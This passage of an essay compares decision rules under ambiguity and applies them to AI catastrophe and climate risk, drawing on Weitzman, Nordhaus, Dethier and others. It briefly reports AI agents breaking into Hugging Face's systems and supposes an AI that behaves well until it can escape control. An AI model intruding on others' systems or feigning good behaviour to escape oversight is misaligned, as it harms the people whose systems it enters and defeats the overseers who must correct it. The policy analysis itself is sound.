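With almost no aversion, this rule is the same as expected utility. As aversion increases, the scores approach 10 and 8, the figures from the worst-prior rule. The government should require the safeguard once *a* exceeds about 0.14.

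That number depends on the units of loss. If the same catastrophe counted as 1,000 units and the safeguard as 30, the threshold would be 0.014. A more intuitive test is a danger whose expected loss is equally likely to be 0 or 10 in the original units. Someone at the threshold would accept a known expected loss of up to 6.6 to avoid it, although the average is 5.

One objection is that the rule requires weights on the models, when the lack of such weights created the problem. Heal and Millner accept that the weights are subjective, but they value the rule because it keeps them separate from the probabilities within each scientific model and lets a government be more cautious when the models disagree. For climate sensitivity, the distinction between weights and probabilities is fairly clear. For AI catastrophe, the three priors are themselves mostly judgments, so there is less reason to treat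 the weights on them as different in kind from the probabilities they contain.

The rules differ more in how much a safeguard may cost than in whether to require one. For each rule, the table gives the highest cost at which the government should require the safeguard in the original example.

| Rule | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|
| Unanimity, if the safeguard is not yet in place | 0.05 |
| Expected utility with equal weights | 1.85 |
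| Minimax regret | 2.5 |
| Half the weight on the worst prior, half on the best | 2.5 |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, *a* = 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 5 |
| Unanimity, if the safeguard is already in place | 5 |

At a cost of 1 unit, every rule except unanimity would favour introducing it. A government that hasn't decided how to deal with ambiguity can therefore still justify some inexpensive precautions.

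### Twenty estimates of climate sensitivity

*Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2012) applied smooth ambiguity aversion to 20 published probability distributions of climate sensitivity, giving each the same weight. Millner and colleagues saw no objective way to combine the distributions. The studies use overlapping data, and the temperature record can't serve as an independent test because researchers already used it to produce the distributions.

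They used Nordhaus's model of the climate and economy to compare business as usual with a policy that would limit carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to twice its pre-industrial level. To express the benefit of the limit as a single number, they converted each future path of consumption into an equally good constant level, and calculated how much higher that level was with the limit.

The answer depended on how harmful extreme warming is assumed to be. Nordhaus's damage function and a steeper one from Weitzman gave different answers, although the two functions agree about moderate warming.

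| Warming | Loss of output, Nordhaus | Loss of output, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 °C | 6.5% | 25% |

With Weitzman's damage function and a very low discount rate, limiting carbon dioxide was worth about 20 percent of consumption to someone with no aversion to ambiguity, and about 45 percent to someone at the top of the range of aversion considered plausible. With Nordhaus's function, aversion to ambiguity made very little difference, because the 20 distributions differ most in their upper tails, which matter little if even extreme warming does only modest damage.

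Even without any aversion to ambiguity, the limit was worthwhile in every case they tested, so the new rule strengthened a recommendation that expected utility already gave. They compared fixed policies rather than calculating the best one, and treated only climate sensitivity as ambiguous. Drouet and colleagues later included disagreements about damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and Heal and Millner report that the choice of decision rule could still change which policy looked best.

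Millner and colleagues also found that more aversion to ambiguity always justifies cutting emissions further if the scientific models that predict the worst outcomes are also the ones in which further cuts do the most good. The safeguard in the AI example meets this condition, since halving the probability of catastrophe saves 5 units if that probability starts at 10 percent but only 0.05 units if it starts at 0.1 percent.

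But some safeguards may work only if AI turns out to be easy to control. If such a safeguard halves the lower two probabilities but leaves the 10 percent probability unchanged, the worst expected loss is 13 with it and 10 without it. A government that follows the worst-prior rule should therefore refuse to pay anything for it. Aversion to ambiguity favors safeguards that work when the danger is greatest, and may count against others.

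### Which priors to admit

These rules require a set of priors, and a small change to that set can reverse what they recommend. If the highest prior is 5 percent instead of 10, the worst expected loss is 5 units without the safeguard and 5.5 with it, so the worst-prior rule no longer recommends the safeguard. If the government instead includes every figure from the reviewers of Carlsmith's chain, the highest prior is above 77 percent, and the same rule justifies paying at least 38.5 units for the safeguard.

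Expected utility also depends on the choice of priors, so it is unfair to present this dependence as a special defect of the alternatives. Adding a fourth prior of 50 percent to the original three, with equal weights, raises the average probability from 3.7 to 15.3 percent, and the government should then require the safeguard.

One bad prior can still do more damage under the worst-prior rule than under expected utility. Suppose the government takes the original average of 3.7 percent and gives 1 percent of the weight to a prior of 77 percent. The average rises to only about 4.4 percent, and a government maximizing expected utility still rejects the safeguard. The worst-prior rule doesn't weight priors, so someone has to decide whether the 77 percent prior belongs in the set. If it is included, it can determine the decision by itself.

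Published studies are a reasonable starting point for choosing a set of priors about climate sensitivity. For AI, the priors would come largely from individual judgments, so a person who wanted strict rules could get them by stating a higher probability. A government could reduce this danger by rejecting any prior that comes without an argument or fits poorly with what has already happened. That would make its choice of priors easier to defend, but it wouldn't be enough to distinguish sharply between a probability of 5 percent and one of 10 percent.

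### Plans that change after new information

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) argues that these rules lead to absurd behaviour when people make decisions in stages. Its example is another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 120 balls. Of these, 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The table shows what four $10 bets are worth under the worst-prior rule.

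| The bet pays $10 if the ball is | Lowest expected payment |
|---|---|
| black | $3.33 |
| red | $0 |
| black or yellow | $3.33 |
| red or yellow | $6.67 |

Someone who follows the rule prefers black to red, because there might be no red balls. She also prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", because she knows that exactly 80 balls are red or yellow. This breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, since adding the same prize for yellow to the bets on black and red reverses her preference.

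Suppose she can pay a small fee that adds a $10 prize for yellow. She will then learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, choose whether to bet on red or black. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on red, because red and yellow together cover 80 balls for certain. If she doesn't pay, her best plan is to bet on black.

Now she learns that the ball isn't yellow. She can't recover the fee, and she can no longer win the yellow prize. If she keeps to her plan, her choice between red and black depends on whether she paid the fee, even though the fee has no effect on either bet. Economists usually regard this as the sunk cost fallacy.

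She could reconsider instead. The chance of black is now between one third and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and two thirds. She should therefore bet on black under the worst-prior rule, even if she paid the fee planning to bet on red. Similarly, a government might adopt a safeguard as part of a plan for responding to later test results, then not want to follow the plan when the results arrive.

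Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that a person who expects such reversals may refuse free information to prevent them. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that this behaviour stops looking unreasonable once one sees the trade-offs that ambiguity creates. Someone who knows that certain news would make her abandon a good plan has a reason to avoid that news. But a regulator who declined to see a safety test for this reason would be hard to defend in public.

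Heal and Millner also note a technical reply, that the worst-prior rule can be consistent over time if the set of priors is rectangular. In a rectangular set, if one prior includes some probability for the first piece of news and another includes some probability for what follows it, the set also includes a prior that combines the two.

In the urn example, this would require the set to include a two-thirds chance of yellow and, if the ball isn't yellow, a one-third chance of black. The overall chance of black would then be one ninth, although everyone knows that a third of the balls are black. With the enlarged set, she would prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Her plans would be consistent, but she would have lost the preference that Ellsberg was trying to justify. The fix has a serious drawback when people know something definite about the overall probability.

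Heal and Millner also mention a version of smooth ambiguity aversion that is consistent over time without this restriction. More generally, they deny that one set of axioms must suit every decision. They compare Savage's axioms to Euclid's, which work well over small distances but fail on the surface of a sphere. This is a good reason not to treat every violation of Savage's axioms as irrational, but it doesn't show that violations are harmless when a government makes many decisions over many years.

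Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude unanimity and minimax regret from their objection, so it does not apply to every rule in this section. They also think Ellsberg's choices have a simpler explanation. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet on an unknown urn may have chosen what is in it, so people learn to be suspicious. They carry this habit into experiments where nobody is cheating. On this account, caution is sensible when someone else can manipulate the odds. A regulator who sees only the test results a company chooses to publish is in this position, and may be right to distrust them even if ambiguity itself deserves no special treatment.

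### Worst cases on both sides

Climate policy has an ambiguous downside too, because nobody knows exactly what cutting emissions will cost. Millner and colleagues thought this uncertainty much less important than the uncertainty about extreme warming. Even a cost of 10 percent of world output, at the very high end of the estimates, seemed small to them compared with a lasting global catastrophe.

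For AI, it is less obvious whether the worst case is worse with precautions or without them. Sunstein sees the appeal of trying to eliminate the worst outcome under Knightian uncertainty, but argues that this leads to serious problems when the precaution imposes high risks and costs, eliminates large benefits or "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own.

The problem of high costs is worst for Wald's maximin. Suppose a ban would remove all risk of catastrophe at a cost of 50 units. Maximin recommends the ban because 50 is less than 100, the loss from a catastrophe. Maxmin expected utility rejects it because 50 is more than 10, the largest expected loss under any prior. It would recommend the ban only if at least one prior put the probability of catastrophe above 50 percent.

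The rule can still ignore lost benefits when it uses expected utilities. Suppose that, without the safeguard, AI has a 0 to 10 percent chance of producing a medical breakthrough worth 100 units, and that the safeguard would prevent it. The least favourable prior for going without the safeguard gives the breakthrough no chance, so the worst expected losses are still 10 and 8. Under this rule, the government should require the safeguard even if the breakthrough were worth a million units.

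The breakthrough does change the results under other rules. The largest regret from having the safeguard rises from 2.95 to 12.95, which makes the case against it much stronger. Under the weighted rule, the worst case now needs a weight of about 0.87 instead of 0.6 to justify the safeguard. A government that thinks the benefits of AI may be enormous therefore has good reason to consider more than the worst prior.

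Precautions can also create risks. If strict rules in one country push developers to move to a less careful one, the safeguard might raise the probability of catastrophe. Suppose it could add 0 to 4 percentage points. The worst expected loss with the safeguard is then 12 units (3 from its cost, 5 from the remaining 5 percent risk and 4 from the added risk). Doing nothing has a worst expected loss of 10 units, so under the worst-prior rule it is now the better choice.

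The recommendation changes once the possible increase exceeds 2 percentage points, and there may not be enough evidence to tell whether it does. Opponents of regulation can reverse the recommendation by describing a bad enough side effect, and supporters can reverse it again by describing a worse catastrophe. The rule works best when one option is clearly safer and its downsides have a known limit.

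### Thresholds instead of probabilities

Some arguments for caution require only that the probability be above some low figure. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that there is at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligent AI within a decade, and that nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it. It concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions, but does not specify what form they should take.

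This avoids a dispute between people who put the probability at 2 percent and those who put it at 20. But the probability alone can't justify a particular measure. A 1 percent chance of losing 100 units justifies paying up to 0.5 units to halve it, so it wouldn't justify the safeguard in the example, which costs 3. One reader of the post objected that current safety research does not measurably reduce the risk. If that were true, even a high probability would not justify spending money on that research.

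AI developers have taken a different approach by setting capability thresholds. A developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and commits to extra safeguards if a model appears to have it. These might include tighter security against theft or limits on who can use the model. The developer can decide whether a model has passed the threshold without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

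An observed failure, like a score on a test of dangerous abilities, can give a company a reason to act before anyone has settled the probability of extinction. OpenAI paused parts of its development work after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

Whether such a trigger is a rule for ambiguity depends on how the developer chose it, because a threshold can rest on an ordinary probability judgment. Suppose a model is more likely to pass a test of some dangerous ability in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. A developer who uses expected utility with equal weights starts with a 3.7 percent probability of catastrophe and needs more than 6 percent to justify the safeguard. A pass that is 1.7 times as likely in the dangerous world would be enough. By choosing such a test as the trigger, the developer has in effect judged that a pass raises the probability above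 6 percent.

The other rules would require different amounts of evidence to change the decision. Under the unanimity rule, a developer without the safeguard would adopt it only when the lowest prior had risen from 0.1 to 6 percent, which requires evidence 64 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. Under the worst-prior rule, the safeguard should already be in place, and the developer could remove it only when the highest prior had fallen from 10 to below 6 percent, which requires evidence about 1.7 times as likely in the safe world as in the dangerous one.

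Where a developer places the burden of proof is a better clue to its decision rule than the lack of a probability estimate. A commitment to add safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous resembles the unanimity rule, with release as the status quo. A commitment to keep safeguards until tests show that the model is safe is closer to the worst-prior rule. Both require someone to decide how strong the evidence must be, which involves a rough judgment about probabilities and consequences even if nobody writes it down.

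Thresholds still have a practical advantage over an explicit probability. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent may agree that a certain ability would be alarming, and outsiders can check whether a model has it. Setting the threshold before the test makes it harder for a developer to reinterpret an inconvenient result, although the developer can still change its mind if it can rewrite its own commitments. Thresholds also don't protect against an ability that nobody thought to test for.

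## Holding climate and AI risk to the same standard

A government might count a small chance of extreme warming when it sets climate policy, but refuse to count a small chance of AI catastrophe when it sets AI policy. The argument for treating them differently has three premises:

- The upper tail of climate sensitivity rests on physics and data.
- Probabilities of AI catastrophe rest on personal judgment.
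- Only probabilities that rest on physics and data belong in a policy calculation.

The premise about AI is largely true of extinction, for which nobody has a frequency or a tested model. It is less true of smaller harms such as computer intrusions, which researchers can count. The premise about climate is true of moderate warming, but the fat-tail argument depends on extreme warming, for which there is much less evidence.

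### How much of the climate tail is evidence

In 2011 Weitzman fitted a power law and a normal distribution to climate sensitivity. Both gave a 50 percent chance of more than 3 °C and a 15 percent chance of more than 4.5 °C. He then calculated how far the planet might eventually warm if greenhouse gases levelled off at 700 parts per million, two and a half times their pre-industrial level.

| Chance of eventual warming above | Power law | Normal |
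|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 25% | 29% |
| 10 °C | 3.2% | 0.1% |

For a government worried about 5 °C, the choice of curve hardly matters. At 10 °C, the probabilities they give differ by a factor of about 30, even though both curves fit his starting figures equally well. He called any attempt to attach probabilities to sensitivities above 4.5 °C "little more than conjectural speculation". Later research has made such high values look less likely, but the shape of the tail beyond 5 °C is still largely the analyst's choice.

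Weitzman had a physical mechanism in mind for the worst cases. Deposits under the sea floor hold methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, with roughly as much carbon as all other fossil fuels combined. If the water above them warmed, some of the methane might escape over several centuries and cause further warming. He described the probability of this as very small, unknown and "decidedly nonzero". So the mechanism is physically possible, but its probability is still a judgment.

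A policy calculation also needs an estimate of the damage, and nobody has a reliable one for 10 °C of warming. The damage formula in Nordhaus's model gives a figure, but Weitzman acknowledged that it was meant only for small temperature changes. Nordhaus called estimates of climate damage "extremely crude" and noted that few studies looked at warming above 2.5 °C.

Researchers can work out some of the effects of extreme warming from physiology. Weitzman cites Sherwood and Huber's estimate that, with 11 to 12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat and humidity would kill a person after about six hours. Even someone resting in the shade, soaked with water, in a gale would die. But to estimate the resulting loss of welfare, an economist has to guess how many people would move, whether they would fight, and which governments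 would survive.

The recommended emissions cuts also depend on how a model treats the damage from warming. Standard models assume that higher consumption can make up for higher temperatures, which is reasonable if the main effects are more expensive food and more air conditioning. If warming mostly harms things that money can't easily replace, such as health and wildlife, Weitzman found that the same kind of model implies that emissions should be cut much more deeply, even with no uncertainty about temperature.

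If a policy calculation may use only probabilities that rest on physics and data, it has to leave out warming of 10 °C as well as AI extinction. A looser rule that allowed judgments informed by some evidence would let in extreme warming, but also some estimates of AI catastrophe. It is hard to find a rule that separates the two dangers without simply listing which ones to count.

Leaving a catastrophe out of a calculation has the same effect as treating it as impossible. Weitzman objected to economists who, in effect, did this with small and imprecise probabilities. His argument that ignorance fattens the tail of a distribution can't be used to decide how much weight to give AI catastrophe, because there is no ready scale for measuring it. But anyone who uses that argument for climate can't consistently ignore AI catastrophe just because the evidence is poor.

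### What Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed about

In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, the philosopher Corey Dethier argues that the dispute over the tail of climate risk is mainly about which possibilities economists should count, rather than about facts. In 2007 Nordhaus wrote that his model assumed no outcome would wipe out humanity or destroy civilisation, whereas Weitzman wanted such outcomes included. But both thought these outcomes very unlikely, and neither thought anyone could say how unlikely. Nordhaus stressed how uncertain they were, and Weitzman never claimed that they were even moderately likely.

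Dethier doesn't think the dispute is mainly about economic theory either. Much of the later literature examines the assumptions that make Weitzman's result infinite, but Weitzman used the infinite result only to illustrate how much the answer depends on outcomes economists usually leave out. Showing that his model is unrealistic therefore does little to weaken his point, unless the answer depends much less on those outcomes in a realistic model.

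To explain what remains, Dethier borrows a problem from the theory of knowledge. Suppose someone does a sum and then learns that she may have taken a drug that impairs her arithmetic. She now has a reason to trust her answer less, but no reason to prefer a different one. Some philosophers think she may still believe her answer while doubting that she ought to, while others think the doubt has to reduce her confidence in the answer itself.

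Nordhaus resembles the first group because he would use the distribution the evidence best supports and keep doubts about it separate. Weitzman would build those doubts into the distribution, which makes its tail fatter.

The comparison is imperfect because Nordhaus and Weitzman were advising governments. An individual with too little evidence can fall back on a subjective probability, but Dethier thinks it would be wrong for an expert to present advice that depends heavily on one as if science had established it. This is a good reason to be careful with a figure such as 10 percent for AI catastrophe, and just as careful with a figure for the probability of 10 °C of warming.

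Practical considerations also matter for advice in a way they don't for belief. Nordhaus argued that a single modeller can't account for every uncertainty and that panels of people with different expertise are better placed to try. He also thought governments could act on today's best estimates and adjust when surprises came. Weitzman appealed to precaution. No measurement of the climate could show which was right, so Dethier calls the disagreement methodological.

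He may understate how much they disagreed about the evidence. In 2010 Nordhaus argued that Weitzman should not have averaged the tail figures from his 22 studies. To adapt Nordhaus's example, suppose one group of researchers estimates an average from 10 observations and another from 10,000, and the observations have a standard deviation of 1. The value with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded is about 0.52 above the first group's estimate and 0.016 above the second's. Averaging these two distances gives 0.27, but pooling the observations gives 0.016, so averaging overstates the uncertainty about sixteenfold.

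Nordhaus's objection is sound whenever the studies use at least partly independent evidence. Pooling that evidence makes the tail smaller, but it leaves open how to treat the part that remains uncertain. On that question, Dethier's diagnosis seems right.

### Counting one catastrophe and not the other

Dethier mainly warns against inconsistency. If economists count possibilities that have no precise probability when assessing one danger but not another, some policies will look better than they would if economists counted such possibilities everywhere or nowhere. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, each of which has some ordinary benefits and also reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The units of benefit here are invented.

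| What the government counts | Climate programme | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Neither catastrophe | 4 | 5 |
| Both catastrophes | 9 | 11 |
| Only extreme warming | 9 | 5 |
| Only AI catastrophe | 4 | 11 |

The AI programme is slightly better whether the government counts both catastrophes or neither. If it counts only extreme warming, the climate programme looks nearly twice as good. Counting only AI catastrophe exaggerates the AI programme's lead.

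Dethier adds that following Weitzman consistently would mean using fatter tails for every kind of catastrophe. He suggests that the tail might be much thicker for "a Skynet-style AI" (after the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films), because such a catastrophe is far more speculative than climate catastrophes. He means this as a challenge to Weitzman's approach, and doesn't claim that AI is the greater danger. The remark also can't apply literally to the probability of extinction, which is a single number and has no tail. But it is hard to avoid the underlying point that if ignorance about a danger is a reason to give its worst outcomes more weight, AI should get at least as much extra weight as climate.

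The value of preventing one danger may also depend on how large the others are. Suppose a climate programme would remove a 1 percent chance of civilisation collapsing over the next two centuries. If nothing else threatens civilisation, its chance of surviving rises by 1 percentage point. If independent dangers have a 20 percent chance of destroying it anyway, the rise is 0.8 points, and if they have a 90 percent chance, it is only 0.1 points. On this simple calculation, a high estimate of AI risk makes preventing a distant climate catastrophe less worthwhile. Dethier notes a competing tradition in economics, in which facing one unwelcome risk should never make another more attractive, and he regards the conflict as unresolved.

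### What the climate economists said about other catastrophes

Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's theorem would apply equally to many other dangers. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* quotes his list, which includes biotechnology, nuclear proliferation, asteroids, alien invaders, "runaway computer systems" and "enslavement by advanced robots". It also includes strangelets, hypothetical particles that might turn the Earth into strange matter. He wrote that people would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" if they accepted the theorem.

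In the same passage, Nordhaus said that these dangers may be even more uncertain than global warming, because biology and technology have fewer well-understood constants than geophysics. This is close to Dethier's remark about thicker tails. Because there are many such dangers, a government can't give each an unlimited claim on its budget and has to compare what spending on each would achieve. Their number is still not a good reason to ignore any one of them. In his 2010 draft, Nordhaus used a similar list differently, citing dangers such as asteroids, "robotic enslavement" and financial meltdowns as grounds for paying careful attention to tail events.

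Weitzman accepted that the theorem might also apply to about half a dozen other possible disasters, including runaway computer systems, but replied that this was no reason to stop applying it to climate change. His reply is fair, and by the same reasoning, the theorem's relevance to climate change is no reason to exclude AI.

He still thought climate change was the most worrying of these dangers, but admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He supported this view by comparing climate change with genetically modified crops, whose dangers evolution has in effect already tested, and with asteroids, which have a record of past collisions. An asteroid impact of a size that occurs once in 100 million years has a 1 in 500,000 chance of happening within two centuries. He put the chance of more than 20 °C of warming at 1 percent, which is 5,000 times as large, and rounded that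 ratio up to ten thousand.

He made no such comparison for computers. There is no record of past AI catastrophes comparable to the record of asteroid impacts, and it is hard to think of a natural process that has already tested powerful AI systems and shown them to be harmless. By the standards he used to set aside the other two risks, AI belongs in the same category as climate change.

Weitzman claimed that climate change, unlike other catastrophic risks, had a "smoking gun" in published studies that, crudely combined, gave alarming probabilities. Surveys of AI researchers now give alarming probabilities too, but they record opinions about an event, whereas the climate studies were attempts to measure a physical quantity.

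### The case for a real difference

That distinction leads to a better argument for treating the two dangers differently. Climate sensitivity has an agreed scale and a mechanism that scientists have tested, and researchers can trace how new data change estimates of it. If satellites showed that clouds amplify warming more than expected, people who disagreed about the central value would still agree that their estimates should rise. Researchers might not agree on how an AI system's escape from a test should change their estimates of extinction risk.

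Climate sensitivity is also a property of the planet that research can gradually estimate more precisely. Reason reports that the climate researcher James Annan made this point against Weitzman, suggesting that the uncertainty might reflect present ignorance more than any feature of the climate. The chance of AI catastrophe depends partly on AI systems and rules that don't exist yet, so there may be no fixed value for researchers to estimate.

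These differences are real, but they may only be a matter of degree. *Big Bang, Low Bar* took that view of the differences between the evidence about AI and the evidence about the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, compares the same two cases in more detail. It grants that the engineers who warned against the launch had designed the part that failed, and that no AI researcher is so directly connected to a future system.

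Price and Connelly mainly argue that the evidence needed to dismiss a danger depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. They borrow two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person with a failing heart is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. They conclude that ruling out an existential danger from AI would take very strong evidence, which nobody has produced.

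The shuttle also shows how far estimates can differ even when engineers understand the machine. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in its loss, so the engineers were about right. We could not check estimates of the risk of extinction from AI against a similar record.

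Price and Connelly suggest using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI when the species is at stake. It is unclear what would count as one flight for AI. The risk of extreme warming would also exceed this limit. Of two distributions that fit the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity, even the one with the lighter tail puts the chance of a sensitivity above 10 °C at about 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit.

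A difference of degree can still justify different treatment. An insurer may reasonably cover one danger and refuse another because it has 40 years of claims for the first and only two for the second. But it should also refuse any other danger with only two years of claims. Likewise, a government that wants better evidence than AI forecasters can offer should require equally good evidence for other risks.

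### Comparing the two on five tests

The comparison depends on how severe the outcomes are, so the table treats moderate and extreme warming separately, as it does smaller AI harms and extinction.

| Test | Warming of about 3 °C | Warming of 10 °C | AI intrusions and accidents | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed scale | Yes | For temperature, not damage | Partly | A single event |
| Tested mechanism | Yes | Partly | For some harms | No |
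| Relevant observations | Many | A few ancient climates | A growing number | None |
| Agreement among methods | Fairly good | Poor | Too early to say | Poor |
| Chance to learn before acting | Good, but with long delays | Uncertain | Often good | Perhaps very little |

Climate's advantage on scale is smaller than it looks, because a policy calculation has to include welfare losses, and there is no agreed way to convert 10 °C of warming into a loss of welfare. Extinction needs no such conversion, although people still have to decide how bad it would be.

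Climate risk does much better than AI risk on **mechanism**, because its mechanism has been tested and can be used to estimate what a policy would achieve. Under Weitzman's power law, holding greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 700 cuts the chance of more than 10 °C of warming from 3.2 to 0.83 percent. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an AI safeguard. The calculation matters because a frightening tail justifies paying for a policy only if the policy makes the tail smaller. Dethier points out that Weitzman's basic model includes no policies, so it gives no more reason to spend the money on climate policy than on something unrelated.

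The **relevant observations** for climate include air trapped in ice for up to 800,000 years. Carbon dioxide stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million throughout that time but had passed 390 by 2011, so even this excellent record includes no period with as much carbon dioxide as now. Tens of millions of years ago, the planet was at times very roughly 10 °C warmer than today, with palm trees and alligators near the North Pole. This shows that such a world is possible, though it warmed far more slowly than ours is warming. AI researchers have no past civilisation with powerful AI to study.

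Climate sensitivity can be estimated from physics, recent warming and past climates, and each line of evidence can be used to correct errors in the others. For AI risk, surveys, forecasting tournaments and chains of probabilities all rely on judgments, often from people who have read the same arguments. Agreement among these methods would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between satellite and ice-core data, and their estimates in fact differ widely.

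Nordhaus argued for gradual climate policy largely because people could learn before acting. According to Reason, he defined a catastrophe as a fall in world consumption per person to half its current level or less. His model produced one only if climate sensitivity was 10 °C, damage rose steeply after 3 °C of warming, and nobody responded. Even with the most extreme settings, people had 80 years to end emissions. He therefore favoured a tax that started at $27 per ton of carbon and rose to $90 by 2050 and $200 by 2100.

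Weitzman was less sure that learning would help, because the climate takes centuries to respond fully to greenhouse gases. By the time people discovered that the climate was very sensitive, it might be too late to avoid most of the warming. But he also recognised that heavy early spending on clean energy might prove partly unnecessary, and that nobody could get the money back.

AI developers can learn a lot from small failures, some of which have already led them to pause work. They might learn much less about a system that behaved well until it was able to escape control. Nordhaus remarked about strangelets that there is no point in revising our views in the microsecond after discovering a mistake. If a loss of control were that sudden, governments would have to rely on whatever estimates they already had. When there is little chance to learn from failures, estimates of AI risk are therefore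 less reliable, and waiting for better ones is riskier.

### Which views fit together

Someone can consistently exclude outcomes with no firm probability from both climate and AI calculations, as Nordhaus did for climate in 2007. They would base climate policy on the better-known part of the distribution and AI policy on harms that researchers can count. But Nordhaus relied partly on being able to correct course later. Anyone who extends his approach to AI needs reason to think people could correct a mistake there too, or another way to deal with the risk of extinction, such as a panel that considers it separately.

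Counting both extremes is also consistent. It commits a government to considering pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers in the same way, and to limiting how much it spends on any one of them. The government may still spend much more on one than another. Halving a 1 percent risk prevents as much expected harm as cutting a 5 percent risk by a tenth, if the losses are equal, so the larger risk doesn't automatically justify more spending.

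A government may use different decision rules for climate and AI if it chooses each rule based on the state of the evidence. It could use expected utility for moderate warming and common AI accidents, and an ambiguity rule for 10 °C of warming and human extinction caused by AI. Using expected utility for all climate outcomes and an ambiguity rule for all AI outcomes would be inconsistent, because the probability of extreme warming is ambiguous and the probabilities of some AI harms are not.

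Someone can also consistently count extreme warming and disregard AI extinction if they think AI extinction is far less likely, say one in a billion. But that estimate needs its own argument, because a lack of good evidence for 10 percent is not evidence for one in a billion.

It is inconsistent to accept Weitzman's 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C of warming but reject every figure for AI because it rests on judgment, since Weitzman said his own figure wasn't based on hard science. Likewise, someone who demands action on AI because nobody can rule out extinction can't dismiss 10 °C of warming merely because it is speculative.

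People can also be inconsistent about which estimates they choose. Comparing the most alarming published study of climate sensitivity with the median forecast for AI makes climate look worse through the choice of statistic, and the opposite choice does the same for AI. There may be good reasons to prefer one study or group of forecasters, but they have to concern its quality, not how worrying its answer is.

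Finally, it is inconsistent to count the remote dangers of a technology and ignore those of the remedy. Weitzman asked how the tail of climate change should be compared with the tails of proposed solutions such as nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet). A ban on advanced AI raises the same question, and its side effects and lost benefits are also hard to estimate. A government that counts the risk of human extinction from AI, even though that risk is hard to estimate, can't consistently leave out the effects of a ban on the grounds that they are hard to estimate.
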